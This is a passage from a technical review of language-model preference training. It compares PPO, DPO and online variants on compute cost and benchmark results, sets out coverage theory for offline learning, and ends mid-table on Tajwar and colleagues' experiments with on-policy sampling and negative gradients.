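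A GPU can process all the tokens of a response at once during training, because the whole text already exists. During generation, each token depends on the ones before it, so the model must produce them one at a time. For every new token, the GPU reads the model's parameters from memory again and does little arithmetic with them. Generating many responses together lets the GPU use each read for all of them, but the longest response in a batch can still delay the rest.

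By the count above, generation makes up only 11% of PPO's operations, but Ivison and colleagues found that it took more than 95% of the training time. Newer software has probably reduced this share, but generation is still slow. In *SetGRPO* (2026), an ordinary GRPO step took 82 seconds, including 48 for generation and 18 for grading. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), doubling the number of responses in a GRPO run raised the training time of a 9-billion-parameter model from 93 to 173 hours on 64 H100s.

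Published GPU-hour counts don't always include the same things. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), which compares PPO with GRPO, estimates the GPU-hours an efficient implementation would need. For its terminal tasks, in which the model operates a computer through text commands, it assumes the highest generation speed from a separate test, 1,583 tokens per second on each H100. It leaves out idle time and about 50 GPU-hours of preliminary value-model training shared by all the PPO runs. A developer who trained with PPO once would need GPU time for both.

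### PPO and DPO on dialogue and programming

Xu and colleagues compared PPO with offline DPO and with iterative DPO, which is semi-online because it generates and labels new responses between rounds of training. They trained Llama 2 7B on two dialogue datasets, and they trained Code Llama, a Llama 2 model for programming, on two sets of programming problems.

On HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons, offline DPO scored an average of 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, according to a reward model not used in training. GPT-4 also compared PPO's responses with offline DPO's on 100 queries. PPO won 42, DPO won 30 and 28 were ties. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five. Human raters had similar preferences, choosing PPO 45% of the time and DPO 29%.

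On SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and safety, DPO depended heavily on the starting model and on the choice of pairs.

| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO from a general instruction-following model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
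| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| PPO from the general model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after extra fine-tuning on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues used the DPO model with a 95.8% safety rate and concluded that PPO's responses were more helpful. Another of their DPO models scored higher for helpfulness than the PPO model in that comparison, but it was much less safe. When PPO also had the extra fine-tuning, no DPO model in the table matched it on both helpfulness and safety.

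The largest differences appeared in programming. On APPS, the score is the share of problems that a model solves with at least one of five programs. On CodeContest, the model writes 1,000 programs per problem, runs them on public tests and submits ten for the hidden tests. The table gives the results for Code Llama 34B.

| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
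|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| Offline DPO | not reported | not reported | not reported | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

PPO improved on the starting model more as model size increased. At 7 billion parameters it gave no improvement, with the model solving 30.0% of introductory problems before training and 29.4% after. Iterative DPO did much worse, at 20.9%.

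PPO and DPO had unequal information in these programming experiments. PPO ran tests on each new program, so it kept receiving ground truth about its current mistakes. Offline DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs in the CodeContest dataset. On APPS, iterative DPO also used tests, but only on five programs per problem from the starting model, and it used a solution from the dataset when all five failed. PPO also trained for 16 epochs, while DPO trained for one. The results are strong evidence that PPO can use a verifier well, but much weaker evidence that it beats DPO on a fixed set of human preferences.

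Offline DPO scored zero on CodeContest, where Xu and colleagues report that the model wrote many meaningless pieces of code. They give a toy example of how this might happen. A reference policy chooses each of two responses half the time and never produces a third. The dataset contains one pair, in which the first response beats the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum as soon as the second response has zero probability, wherever the remaining probability goes. A policy that gives 10% to the first response and 90% to the third therefore minimizes the loss. PPO can't learn this policy, because its KL penalty is infinite when a policy gives any probability to a response that the reference policy never produces.

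Tuning made a larger difference than the choice of method. With Code Llama 34B, Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, about half of iterative DPO's score. Advantage normalization, which rescales the weights of the responses in each batch, raised this to 38.1%. A larger batch then raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one raised it to 44.4%. Without these changes, iterative DPO would have scored higher than PPO. For DPO, they report a search over batch sizes and a few values of $\beta$.

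### PPO and DPO with the same preference pairs

Ivison and colleagues controlled the data more closely. They started from TÜLU 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions, and used five preference datasets with at most 60,908 pairs each. For PPO, they trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the same pairs and sampled responses to the same prompts. They tested all the models on 11 benchmarks and averaged the results over six categories.

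PPO had a higher average score than DPO on every dataset, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points. The mean difference of 0.7 points was statistically significant, but the difference varied a lot by category. PPO was better at coding on all five datasets, by an average of 2.9 points. Its average advantage of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena 2023, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO scored 79.4. PPO was 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. The PPO models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain some of their 1.3-point advantage in reasoning.

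Ivison and colleagues also varied the other parts of the training.

| Change | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Data for DPO: StackExchange to UltraFeedback | 56.7 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback labels for DPO: one overall score to an average over several aspects | 60.3 | 61.0 |
| Reward model for PPO: 13 to 70 billion parameters | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| Data for the 13B reward model: UltraFeedback to a mix of datasets | 62.2 | 61.6 |
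| Prompts for PPO with the 70B reward model: more mathematics and coding | 62.8 | 62.4 |

Changing the dataset made about six times as much difference as switching from DPO to PPO. Even scoring the same UltraFeedback responses differently improved DPO by 0.7 points, as much as PPO's average advantage. The quality of the models that wrote the responses mattered less. DPO scored 57.3 when trained on pairs from the strongest models in UltraFeedback and 57.5 when trained on pairs from the weakest.

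Better reward models helped the policy less than expected from their own test scores. Training the 13B reward model on more varied data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank responses, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it got slightly worse. The 70B reward model raised the policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 53% to 58%, but most other scores hardly changed.

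Results were similar when training started from a newer model, Llama 3 8B. DPO averaged 64.1, compared with 64.9 for PPO with an 8B reward model and 65.8 for PPO with a 70B reward model. More than half of the difference between DPO and the best PPO model came from the larger reward model, which offline DPO can use only by relabeling its data.

### Equal operations and equal time

Ivison and colleagues did not measure FLOPs, but the estimate above gives a rough figure for their 13B runs. DPO made three passes over the pairs at $16NT$ per pair, or $48NT$ per prompt. PPO made one pass over the prompts, generating one response to each, which took $18NT$ per prompt. Training the reward model for one pass over the pairs added $12NT$. If responses in the two runs had similar lengths, PPO needed about $30NT$ per prompt, less than DPO.

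On UltraFeedback, PPO took three days on a TPU pod of size 256, plus about ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. PPO scored 1.2 points higher than DPO on this dataset and used fewer operations, but it took about nine times as long.

Ivison and colleagues also made PPO faster by generating responses to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost exactly DPO's 61.0. With training times this close, PPO lost most of its advantage, and it still needed the ten hours for its reward model. Such small differences are hard to interpret because repeating a run may change the score by half a point. The 60-hour run used the same setup as the PPO model that scored 62.2 in the main comparison.

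It is unclear how the extra time could have been spent on DPO. More epochs on the same pairs might only have caused overfitting, and generating new responses would have turned it into iterative or online DPO.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often report their compute, but few compare GRPO or PPO with DPO on text at equal compute. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 20 variants of DPO under identical conditions and also tests SGRPO, a method related to GRPO. SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The algorithms' ranking changed between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so this advantage may not carry over to larger models.

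Whether training is online seems to matter more than the choice between online DPO and GRPO. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that online DPO and GRPO performed similarly on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model, and that both clearly beat offline DPO. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that iterative DPO consistently beats offline DPO but requires more compute.

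An online method can also waste compute. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, studied iterative DPO on mathematics problems and found diminishing returns from more samples per problem. With more samples, the verifier was also more likely to accept a faulty solution. Their method, PACE, matched or beat iterative DPO with 16 samples per problem, using about a fifth of the compute. Comparing offline DPO with the 16-sample version at equal FLOPs would therefore make online training look much less efficient than it can be.

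### Reward models, prompts and length

Even a comparison with equal labels and equal compute would depend on the reward model. Shi, Zhou and colleagues prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) that with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the best behavior. If the reward model is the limited one, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. In their tests on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), RLHF did better when they gave it a perfect reward model and froze half of the policy's layers. Online DPO did better when they trained the whole policy and restricted the reward model.

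Shi and colleagues use this to reconcile the earlier results. They attribute DPO's early win over PPO to a weak reward model based on GPT-2 Large, and PPO's later wins to better rewards. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known, and the experiments also differed in tuning, data and tasks.

PPO can also train on prompts that have no labeled responses. When Ivison and colleagues used the 70B reward model and took PPO's prompts from the GSM8K training set, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46% for the starting model to 62%. This is an advantage of PPO for a developer with a specific task, but the gain comes from using different prompts, so a comparison of the algorithms alone would have to exclude it.

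Length is harder to exclude as an explanation for PPO's advantage. AI judges tend to favor longer responses, and Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which response was more helpful. Ivison and colleagues used the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2, where PPO beat DPO by an average of 3.4 points, but gains on this benchmark can still be misleading. When they trained their best PPO model for three epochs, its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, while its accuracy on GSM8K peaked after one epoch and its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, peaked after half an epoch.

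## How does the coverage of a fixed dataset limit what can be learned?

A prompt has far more possible responses than any dataset can hold. Offline DPO gets no feedback on the missing ones, but training still changes their probabilities, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one. If training makes the responses in the data less likely, others become more likely. The theory of coverage studies how far training on a dataset can control the probabilities of responses outside it. It offers one explanation of why sampling from the current model could help even without new human labels.

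### Measuring coverage

Suppose a policy $\mu$ wrote the responses in a dataset. The coverage coefficient of another policy $\pi$, also known as the concentrability coefficient, is the largest ratio between their probabilities:

$$C(\pi) = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

A low coefficient means good coverage. With a coefficient of 10, $\pi$ generates no response more than ten times as often as $\mu$ does, so a reward model's average error on $\pi$'s responses is at most ten times its average error on the dataset.

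Global coverage requires a low coefficient for every possible policy, including one that always gives the same rare response. Language models give every response some probability, so the coefficient is always finite, but it can be very large. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about $8\times10^{-31}$, so a policy that always wrote it would have a coefficient above $10^{30}$.

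Local coverage is a weaker condition than global coverage because it applies only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), Song, Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the reference policy generated the dataset, offline DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF.

### Two policies with the same DPO loss

The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so estimating it requires samples from the policy. DPO's loss contains log-ratios only for the responses in the dataset, so it can't penalize drift on other responses.

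Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a good answer, a weaker answer and nonsense. The dataset compares the two answers many times but never includes the nonsense.

| | Reference policy | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.495 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weaker answer | 0.495 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Nonsense | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.20 | 2.63 |
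| Coverage coefficient | 1 | 10 | 70 |

Both trained policies make the good answer twice as likely as the weaker one. The gap between the two log-ratios is $\log 2\approx 0.69$ for both policies, so they have the same DPO loss for any $\beta$. But policy Q writes nonsense 70% of the time. If an online method sampled from policy Q, most samples would be nonsense with a log-ratio of $\log 70\approx 4.25$, and the KL penalty would push their probability back down.

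Xu and colleagues used a toy example with the same structure to explain DPO's failure on programming problems, but their example relies on an infinite reward gap. Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail even when rewards are bounded and the policy has learned them almost perfectly on the dataset.

Their proof also uses three responses, but the reference policy gives the last one zero probability. DPO treats $\beta\,\rho_\theta(y)$ as the reward of a response, up to a constant for each prompt. Suppose these implied rewards are 0.01 too low for both responses in the data. With $\beta=0.1$, each of them then has $e^{-0.1}\approx 90.5\%$ of its ideal probability, and the remaining 9.5% must go to the unseen response. Because the reference policy never generates this response, the KL divergence is infinite. IPO can fail in the same way, even if training exactly minimizes its expected loss on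 the data distribution.

### How much protection does the KL penalty give?

Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the dataset's responses. Song and colleagues prove that DPO falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times $C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and RLHF by at most a constant times $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

The result for RLHF requires a reward model whose scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy must do at least as well on the KL-regularized objective as the reference policy, which has no penalty. Its penalty therefore can't exceed its gain in reward, which is at most $2R'$, and this limits how far it can drift:

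$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

This guarantee would also fail if the reward model could give nonsense an unlimited score. Song and colleagues consider that unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards. DPO has no separate reward model to clip, and its implied rewards have no natural limit. In this theory, then, RLHF's advantage comes partly from the bounded reward model and partly from measuring the KL penalty on new samples.

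The limit on drift can also be very loose. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, it allows a KL divergence of up to 20. In the three-response example, even a policy that always wrote nonsense would have a KL divergence of only $\log 100\approx 4.6$, so local coverage would include every policy and both coefficients would be 100. If the limit were 0.2, the local coefficient would fall to about 12.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic about the KL penalty in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They cite earlier work on a simplified class of policies, where the guarantees for both PPO and DPO depend on coverage of every candidate policy. The two views are compatible if the region of allowed policies is so large that local coverage is hardly easier to achieve than global coverage.

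### Adding unlabeled samples to DPO

Song and colleagues tested their explanation with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds the missing KL penalty to DPO. At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on labeled pairs from the dataset. It then samples responses from the current policy and uses them only to estimate that policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. These samples need no labels, so HyPO doesn't need a reward model.

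The researchers trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, on Reddit summarization and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The smaller model's win rate varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so the 6-point gain at 2.8 billion parameters is more reliable. HyPO also drifted less than DPO when both trained on the same data for five epochs.

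To test general chat, the researchers trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, its score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO but was 8.09 with HyPO.

These results suggest that new samples can help without new judgments. However, HyPO adds a second penalty to DPO's existing one, so stronger regularization overall may explain some of the gain. HyPO also had a lower win rate than PPO on summarization. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may therefore miss part of the benefit of online RLHF. They suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better.

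### Coverage of features

The coefficients so far treat every response as unrelated to the others, but a model that learns to prefer one polite answer will probably prefer similar ones too. Theorists represent this with features, numbers that describe a response. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a dataset only has to vary enough in every feature for a learner to estimate the weights.

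Song and colleagues construct a case in which generalization through features lets DPO find the best response even though it is missing from the data. DPO gives that response some probability and doesn't raise the probability of any response in the dataset. So DPO can still learn when the data covers individual responses poorly, if the features generalize well. However, a response in the dataset with nearly the same features as the best response may gain probability instead, in which case the policy would still be close to the best policy.

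### How each batch can improve the next

All of these results treat coverage as fixed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* studies how it changes when each new batch comes from the latest policy. Its policies multiply the starting policy's probabilities by a factor that depends on the features, with one adjustable weight per feature:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big)$$

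Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\phi$ lists the features and $\theta$ lists their weights. The goal of training is to find the weights $\theta^*$ of the best policy. The coverage coefficient now compares how much the features vary between responses, and it is high if the best policy's responses differ in ways that the sampled responses rarely do. Let $C(r)$ be the largest coefficient among policies whose weights are within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$, and let $R$ be the largest possible distance from $\theta^*$ at the start.

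For an offline learner with $n$ pairs from the starting policy, the error in the weights falls no faster than $\sqrt{C(R)/n}$ in the worst case. No change to the loss can avoid this limit, because it follows from the information in the data. On-policy DPO instead samples a batch, trains to the minimum of the loss, and samples the next batch from the result. If a policy starts a round at distance $r_k$ and the batch has $n$ pairs, its distance afterwards is at most about

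$$r_{k+1}\approx\sqrt{\frac{C(r_k)}{n}}$$

This leaves out constants and logarithms. A policy closer to the best one has better coverage, so its next batch is more informative. The table shows this effect for batches of 3,000 pairs and a starting distance of 4, using $C(r)=e^{2r}$, a general upper limit on the coefficient.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
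| 1 | 4.00 | 2,981 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 7.3 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.02 |

If all 9,000 pairs came from the starting policy, the coefficient would stay at 2,981 and the same formula would give a distance of 0.58. The batches also have to be large enough for the first round to reduce the distance. With 100 pairs per batch, the formula gives a distance of 5.5 after that round, which is larger than at the start. The theorem therefore requires a batch size of at least the order of $C(R)$.

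An offline learner needs on the order of $C(R)/\epsilon^2$ pairs to bring the distance down to $\epsilon$. On-policy DPO needs about $R^2/\epsilon^2$ or $C(R)\log(R/\epsilon)$, whichever is larger. If $C(r)$ grows fast enough, the middle batches can be smaller than the first, which needs many labels because coverage is poor, and the last, which needs many for precision.

The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the annotator labels every new pair according to the true preferences. It also assumes that some choice of weights gives exactly the best policy, and that this policy's responses vary in every feature. Coverage must grow smoothly with distance, which the paper considers a weak condition. Rewards must stay within a moderate range because the required batch size grows exponentially with that range. Even then, the constant in the batch-size condition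 is about 2,800 before accounting for the number of features, so the theorem is more useful for comparing rates than for choosing a batch size.

The assumption about labels limits how much the theorem explains. The theorem compares methods that receive true labels on different responses, so on-policy DPO gets new information about preferences in every round. PPO with a fixed reward model receives no new true labels, and neither did the online runs of Tang and colleagues.

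The paper's experiments use a reward model as the annotator. On Reddit summarization with Pythia 1.4B, on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while offline DPO stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass over the data. The offline runs reused the first round's responses, so the on-policy runs had more distinct responses and labels as well as newer ones. On general chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate of 32.0% and reached 41.3% after three epochs of offline DPO. With on-policy DPO, it reached 39.8% after the first round, 43.2% after the second and 45.4% after the third.

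### Searching for responses the policy rarely writes

Ordinary sampling may take a very long time to find a good response if the reference policy almost never writes it. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove this for online DPO with only two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference policy with which online DPO can fail for

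$$T=\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds, each with one pair. In these failures, every policy along the way is at least 0.125 short of the best value of the KL-regularized objective. That means about 6 rounds at $\beta=0.05$, but 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. Offline and iterative DPO have the same problem. The common setting of $\beta=0.1$ is just outside the range of the proof.

Their method, XPO, encourages the policy to try something different. In each round, it samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, then has an annotator compare them. It adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of the responses sampled from the reference policy:

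$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{XPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ is a response from the reference policy, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ is summed over all the pairs so far, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of exploration. Lowering the probabilities of the $\tilde y_i$ leaves more probability for responses that the reference policy rarely generates. If those responses are bad, the annotator's labels will correct the policy in later rounds.

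XPO's guarantee depends on coverability, $C_{\text{cov}}$, which measures how well the best possible dataset could cover all candidate policies. In the three-response example, a dataset with equal shares of each response would give a coefficient of 3, compared with 100 for the reference policy's own responses. After $T$ rounds, XPO's shortfall is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}/T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. XPO therefore avoids the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$.

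The guarantee assumes that the model can represent the best policy, that the log-ratios of all candidate policies have a known limit, and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes that training finds the minimum of the new loss in every round. The extra term makes that minimum harder to find, and Xie and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow as $\beta$ shrinks.

One experiment compared XPO with iterative DPO over three rounds, starting from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Iterative DPO scored 27.3% and 24.9. Results on these benchmarks can differ by 3 to 4 points between runs with different random seeds, so the gains could be noise.

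### Choosing which responses to compare

The choice of response pairs affects how quickly DPO learns, even without a search for new responses. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) measure the largest error in the reward gaps that a policy implies. They assume true rewards between 0 and 1, a separate parameter for every response, and access to the exact gradient of the loss. When both responses in a pair are drawn uniformly at random from all responses, the error after $T$ updates is at most $0.588^T$. A mixed sampler lowers this bound to $0.611^{2^T-1}$. After five updates, the bounds are 0.07 and about $2\times10^{-7}$.

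The mixed sampler draws some pairs uniformly. In the rest, one response tends to have a high implied reward and the other a low one. DPO responds weakly to errors on such pairs because the sigmoid is nearly flat when the reward gap is large. Drawing them more often compensates for this and cancels most of the error in each update. With noisy gradients, the error falls quickly only until it reaches about 14 times the noise level, and only if the noise is small. The researchers leave open whether uniform sampling would do worse in that case.

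In the language-model experiments, samples from the current policy replace the uniform draws. The other pairs come from combining the next-token scores of the current and reference policies in different proportions. A reward model labels the pairs, and the table shows win rates against the reference policy on test prompts after three rounds.

| Source of pairs | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
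| Reference policy | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One response from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Most of the improvement came from sampling from the current policy. The same reward model labeled the training pairs and calculated the win rates, so some of the gains may reflect over-optimization. The theory doesn't predict the largest difference in the table, because it treats sampling from the reference policy and from the current policy as versions of the uniform method. The two versions focus on different responses but converge at the same rate.

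*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proposes another sampler that takes half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that varies the features as evenly as possible. In theory, two rounds are enough, and the required batch size no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. A developer could collect the fixed half before training, but finding that distribution requires solving an optimization problem for every prompt, over all its possible responses.

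### Being cautious with a fixed dataset

A developer who can't collect new responses can still make the policy avoid those that the data covers poorly. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak for this. They replace it with a penalty based on the $\chi^2$-divergence, which is equivalent to penalizing an average version of the coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{avg}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

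In the three-response example, this average is 1.9 for policy P and 49 for policy Q. Their KL divergences, 0.20 and 2.63, are much closer together.

The resulting method, $\chi$PO, replaces $\log z$ in the DPO loss with $z+\log z$, where $z=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for each response. A policy can then make a rare response much more likely only if it also implies a very large reward for that response. With $\beta=0.1$, policy Q implies that nonsense is better than the weaker answer by 0.58 under DPO, but by 7.6 under $\chi$PO. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a gap of 7.6 is impossible. The theory requires a limit on these implied gaps, and a limit of 2 would exclude policy Q but allow policy P, whose gap is 1.2.

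Huang and colleagues prove that $\chi$PO can compete with any policy $\pi$ that the data covers well. With the right $\beta$, its shortfall is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C_{\text{avg}}(\pi)/n}$ for $n$ pairs. Poor coverage of other policies doesn't affect this bound, although it can make DPO fail. The best $\beta$ depends on how well the data covers $\pi$, which is usually unknown. Without that information, the bound is proportional to $C_{\text{avg}}(\pi)/\sqrt{n}$ instead.

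The proof for $\chi$PO assumes that the reference policy generated the responses, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the model can represent the best policy under the new penalty. The bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards. $\chi$PO has no way to learn that a response missing from the data is good, which is what XPO is designed to do. The same penalty also works with a reward model and online sampling, so caution about uncertain rewards doesn't require offline training.

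### Results that coverage doesn't explain

A coverage coefficient involves a maximum or an average over every possible response, so no one can calculate it exactly for a large language model. Developers therefore can't use the theory to predict how much online training would improve a particular model. The theory does suggest that sampling from the current model should help more when the reference policy rarely writes the best responses, and Tajwar and colleagues found that sampling matters most in this case.

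Coverage explains other results less well. It depends on which responses a dataset contains and how often they appear, so it can't explain why Tang and colleagues found that shuffling an online run's data hurt IPO but not supervised learning on the winners. It's also hard to explain why offline training on pairs from the final online policy brought little improvement, since those responses should have covered the best policy well if the final policy was close to it. One possible reason is that the theory assumes training finds the minimum of the loss, which a neural network that starts from a weaker policy may never reach.

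## What do on-policy sampling and negative gradients each contribute?

Tang and colleagues' shuffling test suggested that the timing of samples may matter mainly for losses with a negative gradient. Tajwar and colleagues tested on-policy sampling and negative gradients separately and together. They found that both help most when the reference policy rarely produces the best responses.

### Where the reward peaks and where the data lie

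The experiments vary how often the reference policy already generates the highest-reward responses. If it generates them often, training has to shift little probability. The experiments also vary how closely the preference data resemble the reference policy's responses. If the two differ, a reward model trained on the data may score the policy's first samples inaccurately.

The simplest test is a bandit problem, in which the policy gives one response and receives a reward for it. The prompt is a single token from a vocabulary of 100, and the response is ten tokens from the same vocabulary. Each token $a$ scores $\exp(-((a-70)/10)^2)$ in one version of the task, $R_1$, and $\exp(-((a-20)/10)^2)$ in the other, $R_2$. The reward is the average score over the response's tokens, so the best response is ten 70s in $R_1$ and ten 20s in $R_2$.

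The reference policy most often generates tokens around 15, and it generates token 20 about eight times as often as token 70. If it chooses each token independently, a sequence of ten 70s is about a billion times less likely than a sequence of ten 20s. The policy is a transformer with only 0.9 million parameters, and it trains on the true reward, so errors in a reward model do not affect the results.

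Three language tasks add a learned reward model, but the reward depends only on the length of the response. In Min Length, shorter is better. In Mode Length, the best response has the dataset's average length of 203. In Skew Length, shorter is also better, but the researchers cut 95% of the responses in the preference data to random, usually short lengths.

| Task | Does the reference policy often write the best responses? | Do the preference data resemble its responses? |
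|---|---|---|
| Min Length | No | Yes |
| Mode Length | Yes | Yes |
| Skew Length | No | Mostly not |

They did not test the fourth combination, in which the best responses are common but the data are unrepresentative.

### Fresh and stale samples

Tajwar and colleagues controlled how fresh the samples were by varying $B$, the number of responses they generated at a time. Each update used 64 responses. With $B=64$, every update used responses from the current policy. With $B=256$, they made four updates before generating again, so the last update used responses from a policy three updates old.

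The bandit experiments used online best-of-N with ten responses per prompt. For the same total number of samples, small and frequent batches gave higher rewards. Large batches slowed learning considerably on $R_1$ but much less on $R_2$.

PPO followed the same pattern on the language tasks. In Min Length, smaller values of $B$ led to shorter responses, and the reward model's score rose faster with $B=64$ or 128 than with 192 or 256. The gaps in that score were much larger in Skew Length. In Mode Length, freshness hardly mattered. REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression (RWR) showed similar trends, though some of their most on-policy runs were unstable. RWR trains on all sampled responses by supervised learning but gives exponentially more weight to those with higher rewards.

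For a more realistic test, Tajwar and colleagues used prompts from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference training. They generated two responses to each prompt with Pythia 1.4B and used a "gold" reward model of human preferences to pick the winner. REINFORCE and RWR scored lower with this reward model as $B$ increased. They expect real preferences to resemble Min Length more than Mode Length because human labelers tend to prefer much longer responses than the reference policy usually writes.

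### Using each sample more than once

Reusing each response for several updates would save generation time. In Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. Online best-of-N did better with two updates than with one for the same number of samples, but heavy reuse hurt it. RWR showed no steady trend on the bandit, where five updates per sample worked better than two, and ten worked better than seven.

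Tajwar and colleagues attribute PPO's tolerance of reuse to its limit on the probability ratio, which reduces the influence of outdated responses. Best-of-N has no such limit, so it keeps raising the probability of old responses, which pulls the policy back toward an earlier version of itself and reduces exploration. PPO also tolerated reuse better than REINFORCE, which has no limit either. However, PPO still learned more slowly when $B$ was large.

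### The same data with and without a negative gradient

The cleanest test of negative gradients adds one term to offline best-of-N on the bandit:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x) + \lambda\sum_{y_j\neq y_{\text{best}}}\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)$$

The first term raises the probability of the best of the ten responses, and the second lowers the probability of the other nine. The weight $\lambda$ was usually 1. The second term has no lower bound, so the researchers applied it only to responses whose probability was above a threshold.

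With this term, best-of-N performed better on both versions of the bandit and matched offline IPO, but it also drifted further from the reference policy. IPO's advantage over the best method without a negative gradient was smaller on $R_2$, and in a simpler bandit with one-token responses, best-of-N beat IPO on $R_2$.

On the language tasks, the researchers compared DPO with supervised training on the chosen responses. DPO produced much shorter responses in Min Length and Skew Length, but the two did equally well in Mode Length. DPO also improved the gold reward more on AlpacaFarm and on UltraFeedback, where they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. These comparisons isolate the negative gradient less well than the bandit test because DPO also weights each pair by how badly the policy ranks it. DPO consistently widened the gap in likelihood between chosen and rejected responses, although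 on AlpacaFarm the chosen ones became less likely too.

### Do the two benefits add up?

Tajwar and colleagues combined on-policy sampling with negative gradients by sampling several responses from the current policy, ranking them with the reward model, and applying the DPO or IPO loss to the resulting pairs. The table shows the results at convergence. The numbers in parentheses appear to be the spread across repeated runs.

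| Method | On-policy sampling | Negative gradient | Bandit $R_1$, reward | Min Length, response length | Skew Length, response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
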